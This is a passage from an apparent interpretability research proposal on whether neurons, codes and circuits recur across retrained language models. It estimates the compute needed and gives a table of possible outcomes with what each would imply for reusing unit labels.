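Sheng and Fu could start soonest, because they have already trained the 15 models. Anyone else could retrain them with about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or roughly 130 hours on one GPU at the speed assumed above, excluding reinforcement learning. Skianis and colleagues could run a similar test on Backpacks, and if they kept their three runs at each size, comparing the senses would take an afternoon.

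### What each outcome would mean

The researchers should write down how they will interpret the results before seeing any. They should check the planted circuits and the repeatability ceiling first, because if either check fails, the other results will be impossible to interpret.

| Outcome | What it would imply |
|---|---|
| The matching misses planted circuits, or pairs neurons that have different roles | The method needs fixing before anyone draws conclusions about the models. |
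| Two extractions from one model differ as much as extractions from two runs | The study can't tell whether the runs differ, and needs a more reliable extraction method. |
| Units match nearly as well in untrained models | The architecture produces the agreement, which says little about what the models learned. |
| Most units match close to the ceiling, and swapping them does little harm | Retraining brings back the same units, and researchers can reuse most labels. |
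| Units with large effects match, but most others don't | Researchers can reuse labels for a common core and must relabel the rest after each run. |
| By-design units match no better than neurons in equally good dense models | The design may make units easier to read, but it doesn't make them more repeatable. |
| Individual units don't match, but small groups predict each other well | The runs hold the same information and divide it differently, so labels need translating between runs. |
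| Units match only when runs share their initial weights | The starting point determines the units, and their recurrence is weak evidence about language. |
| Codes match when only the codebooks are new, but not when the base model is new too | The codes reflect accidents of one base model's training. |
| Units don't match, but the circuits follow the same steps | Researchers can look for the same algorithms in other models, but can't reuse labels for individual units. |
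| Only the models' answers match | An explanation of one run applies to that run alone. |
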